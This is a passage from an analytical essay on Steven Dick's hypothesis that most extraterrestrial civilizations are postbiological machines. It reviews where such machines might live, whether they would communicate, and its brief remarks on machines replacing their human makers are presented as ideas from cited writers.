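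Garrett then puts this window into the Drake equation in place of L. A window of 100 to 200 years gives one or two detectable civilizations, the same result he got in 2024 by assuming that civilizations die after 100 to 200 years. We therefore can't tell from the failure to detect anyone whether civilizations die young or become undetectable, and only the first possibility would undermine Dick's argument. Garrett recognizes that the model is speculative. Growth could level off, and a civilization might leave a powerful beacon running for thousands of years after it had otherwise stopped using radio.

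*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies to the 2024 paper more directly. It accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that a civilization that survives the danger and has autonomous industry would have good reasons to send out at least quiet probes or archives. It also rejects Popov's suggestion, in another 2026 article, that rational machines would not expand because they would lack the human desire for prestige. What is rational depends on one's goals, and a machine whose goal is to preserve knowledge or observe rare biospheres has a reason to travel. The paper describes what survivors would do but does not estimate how many there are, so s remains as uncertain as before.

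### The timetable for Earth

Dick's thousand years is much longer than the predictions he took from others. In 1988 Moravec expected machines as complex as ourselves within a century, and Dick's 2006 abstract refers to a postbiological Earth "in the next several generations." In 1994 Tipler thought the evidence "overwhelming" that people could build a machine as intelligent as a human being in "about thirty-odd years," or roughly 2024 to 2033, though he didn't necessarily expect it to take over. Such predictions have a poor record. According to the Daily Beast's *Have aliens evolved into intelligent machines*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought in 1970 that a computer with human intelligence was three to eight years away.

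Tipler's date no longer looks foolish. In 2025 Garrett thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human cognitive abilities, might arrive before the end of the decade. The Daily Beast reports that Kurzweil expects a computer with human intelligence in 2029 and the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses us, in 2045. All these dates fall within about a century of the first electronic computers. A machine that can do everything people do need not replace them, so none of these forecasts gives a date for a postbiological Earth. But if the change took only a century, here and elsewhere, T would be 100 years instead of 1,000. Machines that lasted 10,000 years would then outnumber biological civilizations if just over one civilization in 100 produced them, rather than just over one in ten.

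## What would follow for the search and for humanity?

If most civilizations are machines, astronomers who look for creatures like us may be looking in the wrong places for the wrong signs. Dick sets out the consequences for SETI in the 2003 paper and repeats most of them in the 2008 paper, but he lists none in the 2006 abstract. His remarks on humanity come almost entirely from the 2003 paper.

| Point | 2003 paper | *New Scientist*, 2008 | 2008 journal paper, as Universe Today reports it |
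|---|---|---|---|
| Search away from planets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intercept signals meant for others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines would rather receive than send | Yes | No | Yes |
| Their minds may be too different from ours for communication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines study young cultures | Yes | No | No |
| The dilemma over L | Yes | No | No |
| Machines usurp humanity (Moravec) | Yes | No | Yes |
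| Machines dominate their makers (MacGowan and Ordway) | Yes | No | No |
| Machines could do great good or evil | Yes | No | No |
| Moral objections may weaken | Yes | No | No |

### Where to look

The machines Dick describes would tolerate vacuum, radiation and temperatures that would kill us, and they could find energy and materials away from planets. SETI scientists therefore need not limit their search to Earth-like planets, or to planets at all. Dick thinks the machines would probably prefer to live elsewhere, and that some might roam the Galaxy as self-reproducing probes. Universe Today suggests quasars, the bright regions around giant black holes, as a location because they offer so much energy.

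This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell an astronomer where to point a telescope. Cirkovic and Bradbury give a more specific answer in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006). They assume that advanced civilizations want to process information as efficiently as possible. They admit this is their most controversial assumption, but argue that a civilization devoted to pleasure would want efficient computers as much as one devoted to achievement. This defense is better than Dick's because it doesn't require intelligence to be any civilization's main goal.

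The rest of their argument is physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kB T ln 2

Here T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, and kB is Boltzmann's constant. At half the temperature, the same energy allows twice as many operations. The coldest available place to dump heat is the empty sky, at about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Starlight keeps solid objects in the Galaxy warmer than that, but it weakens toward the edge. In the outermost regions, an object's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the Galaxy's center, so a computer four times as far out can perform twice as many operations per joule.

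Cirkovic and Bradbury conclude that civilizations will migrate outward until matter becomes too scarce, and that most will end up in a ring near the Galaxy's rim. Supernovae do less damage there. The rim also has fewer heavy elements, which hinders planet formation, but Cirkovic and Bradbury count this as an advantage because more of the original hydrogen is left as fuel.

They predict that radio searches of nearby stars will go on finding nothing, that searches for waste heat in the infrared have a better chance, and that signs of huge engineering projects may turn up at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies. The first prediction is a poor test of their view, because radio searches would also find nothing if the Galaxy were empty. The last is a better test, but they also expect these civilizations to be compact and hard to detect, more like city-states than empires, so a failure to see them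 in another galaxy would be only weak evidence against that view.

The migrants would also gain relatively little. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, estimates that an object far from any star in our part of the Galaxy settles at about 3.5 to 4 kelvin. The lower limit is 2.7 kelvin, so moving from our part of the Galaxy to the coldest possible place would increase efficiency by less than 50%. A civilization would gain much more by moving its computers from a planet at room temperature to the outskirts of its own planetary system, where, at 10 kelvin, each joule could power thirty times as many operations.

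Garrett therefore applies Cirkovic and Bradbury's reasoning to single stars. He imagines swarms of thin panels that collect starlight, compute with it and give off the heat at temperatures between 28 and 5 kelvin. They would orbit a star like the Sun at roughly 100 to 3,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a dim red dwarf at about 4 to 120 times. He calls these swarms Slysh halos, after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient structures of this kind should be cold.

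Even cold machines could be detectable, because all the energy they use has to come out as heat. A colder radiator has to be larger to emit the same amount of heat. Each watt requires about 11 square meters of panel at 30 kelvin and 425 at 12 kelvin. Garrett calculates that existing instruments could detect a halo 33 light-years away if it used 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 3.5 million times as much power as humanity uses. Its panels would have about a fifth the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid.

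Astronomers have observed hundreds of nearby stars at suitable wavelengths while studying dust disks. Garrett thinks these observations could reveal haloes, but he doesn't claim they rule any out, since that would take a new analysis of each star. Natural sources also cause false alarms. Follow-up observations suggest that distant dusty galaxies account for many candidates from Project Hephaistos, a search of five million stars for warmer structures. Unlike a background galaxy, a halo would move across the sky with its star. The halo's spectrum should also differ from that of dust, which radiates less efficiently at long wavelengths.

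Even if machines want as much computing as possible, it is hard to say where they would go, and the Intelligence Principle doesn't settle the question. Garrett discusses an argument by Jason Wright that if building material is scarcer than energy, the best computers are small, hot and close to their star. Curtis and colleagues consider giant black holes. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Cirkovic suggested in 2016 that machines might lie dormant until the universe is colder, though other physicists dispute that waiting would save anything. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* adds that keeping most computers in one efficient place wouldn't necessarily stop a civilization from sending out quiet probes.

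### Would they talk to us?

Dick thinks it unlikely that postbiologicals would want to communicate with "embryonic biologicals such as humans," but they might still talk to each other. In 2003 he cited Shklovskii and Sagan's remark that slow interstellar conversations would suit beings with very long lives. A reply from a star 1,000 light-years away takes 2,000 years, which is a serious problem for us but perhaps not for a machine. We might have to eavesdrop on these conversations. Dick concedes that this would be harder than detecting a signal aimed at us, and that we might have to rethink which frequencies to try.

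He also expects machines to be more interested in receiving messages than in sending them, because receiving adds to their knowledge. People who write messages for other civilizations should therefore consider how to represent ideas to an artificial reader. Some had proposed telling extraterrestrials about altruism, spiritual principles and the arts. Dick asks whether machines would care, and concludes that they would very probably be interested in cultural evolution because it produced them. This reason is weak, since many humans take no interest in biology even though biological evolution produced them.

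Dick's machines are too advanced to want a conversation with us, yet according to the 2003 paper they would "incessantly attempt to increase their knowledge of emerging cultures." He compares them to anthropologists studying our own roots and says they may be closer than we think. The machines could want to learn about us without wanting to talk to us if they could learn what they wanted by watching. But anthropologists talk to living people because it is often the quickest way to find things out, and a machine that wanted to know how we discovered calculus could likewise learn this more easily by asking.

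Cirkovic and Bradbury offer a reason why an advanced civilization might not contact us. Such a civilization can't be sure that its own designs are the best possible, and a younger one might find something it missed. Contact would make the younger civilization more like the older one, and so less likely to do this. The explanation fits Dick's idea of machines that study us, but it doesn't fit the migration hypothesis very well, because the same paper says that civilizations on the rim probably don't know about us. The light now reaching them left the Solar System before our civilization existed.

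*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that artificial intelligences may ignore us until we build one good enough to contribute to theirs. The paper doesn't estimate how good that is, so continued silence can't refute the suggestion. It also uses the Drake equation to calculate that artificial intelligence dominates space in most cases. But the calculation assumes that artificial intelligence dominates wherever it and biological intelligence both exist, which is a large part of what Dick needs to prove.

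Tough was more hopeful in his 2002 response to Dick. He wanted to triple SETI's funding immediately because the knowledge of much older minds could be so valuable, and he urged SETI scientists to study the likely future of artificial intelligence. He also thought that smart machines would send probes to monitor young cultures and help them. If they began long ago, he argued, at least one probe has presumably reached the Solar System, so we should look for it and could also invite it to talk. Eighty scientists, students and artists had already posted an invitation on the Web, where a probe might read it.

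There has been enough time for a probe to arrive. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a craft traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They reject the conclusion that we must be alone, because nobody has searched the Solar System thoroughly. They also report that traces of a civilization on Earth more than about four million years ago would probably not have survived. Tough's probe is therefore hard to rule out, but his expectation that it would help us is easier to question, because no probe is known to have contacted us, even though one could have arrived long ago.

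### Could we understand them?

The last of Dick's consequences is the incommensurability problem. A mind millions of years older than ours might be so different that communication is impossible. His advice about messages could still be useful, because the difficulty need not be equal on both sides. A machine might understand us perfectly well while we understood nothing it sent back, which would give it one more reason to receive rather than send.

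According to *Imagining the Alien*, we may already have made an effectively alien intelligence on Earth, since AI works on very different principles from a brain, and we may learn from it what to look for. People can talk to it, which is somewhat encouraging, but they designed it and trained it largely on human writing, advantages they would not have with extraterrestrial machines.

The philosopher Susan Schneider takes up Dick's subject in *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017). She cites Dick's paper and Cirkovic and Bradbury's, as well as work on consciousness by Bernard Baars and David Chalmers. Dick hardly discusses consciousness, though a galaxy of knowledgeable machines would be very different if they felt nothing.

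We don't need to understand the machines to detect them. We could recognize their waste heat as artificial without knowing what they were computing. Vidal and colleagues recommend looking for many kinds of anomalies, whether or not anyone meant them as messages. In 2025 Garrett likewise recommended searching for large, persistent signs that don't depend on a particular technology.

### The dilemma over L

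In 2003 Dick described L as a "double-edged sword for SETI." If civilizations last a long time, there are many of them, but most have evolved beyond our understanding. If they last only a short time, their minds may be more like ours, but there are few of them.

The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. Suppose one civilization appears each year and we can understand it during its first 1,000 years. If civilizations last 100 years, 100 exist at any time, and we can understand all of them. If they last a million years, a million exist, and we can understand the 1,000 youngest. That is a much smaller share of the total, but ten times as many civilizations. Long lifetimes would reduce the number we can understand only if old civilizations prevented new ones from arising.

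Radio searches would also tend to find civilizations like ours. Garrett notes that slowly developing civilizations stay detectable for longer, so searches are more likely to find them than fast-developing ones. Vidal and colleagues go further and redefine L as the average lifetime of any technosignature, meaning any detectable sign of technology. A structure can outlast its builders, so a short-lived civilization may remain detectable long after it is gone, though we could not talk to it.

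### What happens to the makers

In his 2003 paper, Dick traces the worry about machines replacing people back to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that "the machines are gaining ground upon us." There and in the 2008 paper, he also quotes Hans Moravec, who predicted a world in which the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny." In the longer 2003 quotation, Moravec says we can take pride in the machines when they call themselves our descendants, so he didn't mean the prediction as a warning. Dick comes close to agreeing when he suggests that we could extend the word "humanity" to include them, though this would be little comfort to the people they replace.

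The other writers Dick cites disagree about how the change would happen. MacGowan and Ordway expected machines to dominate, Kurzweil expected people to move into software voluntarily, and Tipler thought intelligent machines would improve our well-being. Dick doesn't say which he finds most likely.

Dick says postbiologicals would have a capacity for "great good or evil" far beyond that of biological beings. They could repair and upgrade themselves and pass on everything they knew, which would make them effectively immortal. How they used their intelligence would depend on their values, as it does with us. Dick takes his examples from science fiction, where Isaac Asimov's robots travel the Galaxy trying to do good and Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers are machines programmed to seek out and destroy life. He thinks evil purposes could come from the makers' programming or from the machines' own later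 evolution. He also cites David Brin's point that killer machines like the Berserkers would explain why we have not heard from anyone.

If there is a real chance of Berserkers, we should think carefully before sending messages. Dick doesn't discuss this when he recommends more work on writing them. Schneider's references include articles by Brin and Shostak on whether we should make ourselves known.

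In the 2003 paper, Dick also accepts that moral objections could slow the change on Earth, though he expects them to weaken over time. He is describing what he thinks civilizations tend to do over hundreds or thousands of years. He proposes no policy to speed up or restrain AI in the 2003 paper, the 2006 abstract or the *New Scientist* article. The closest he comes to advice is his remark that a society fails to increase its intelligence "at its own peril." His conclusion about the universe doesn't support building intelligent machines quickly, though someone could read that remark as a reason to do so. His definition leaves open what happens to the makers, so even if machines were a large majority, we couldn't infer whether their makers were glad to have built them.
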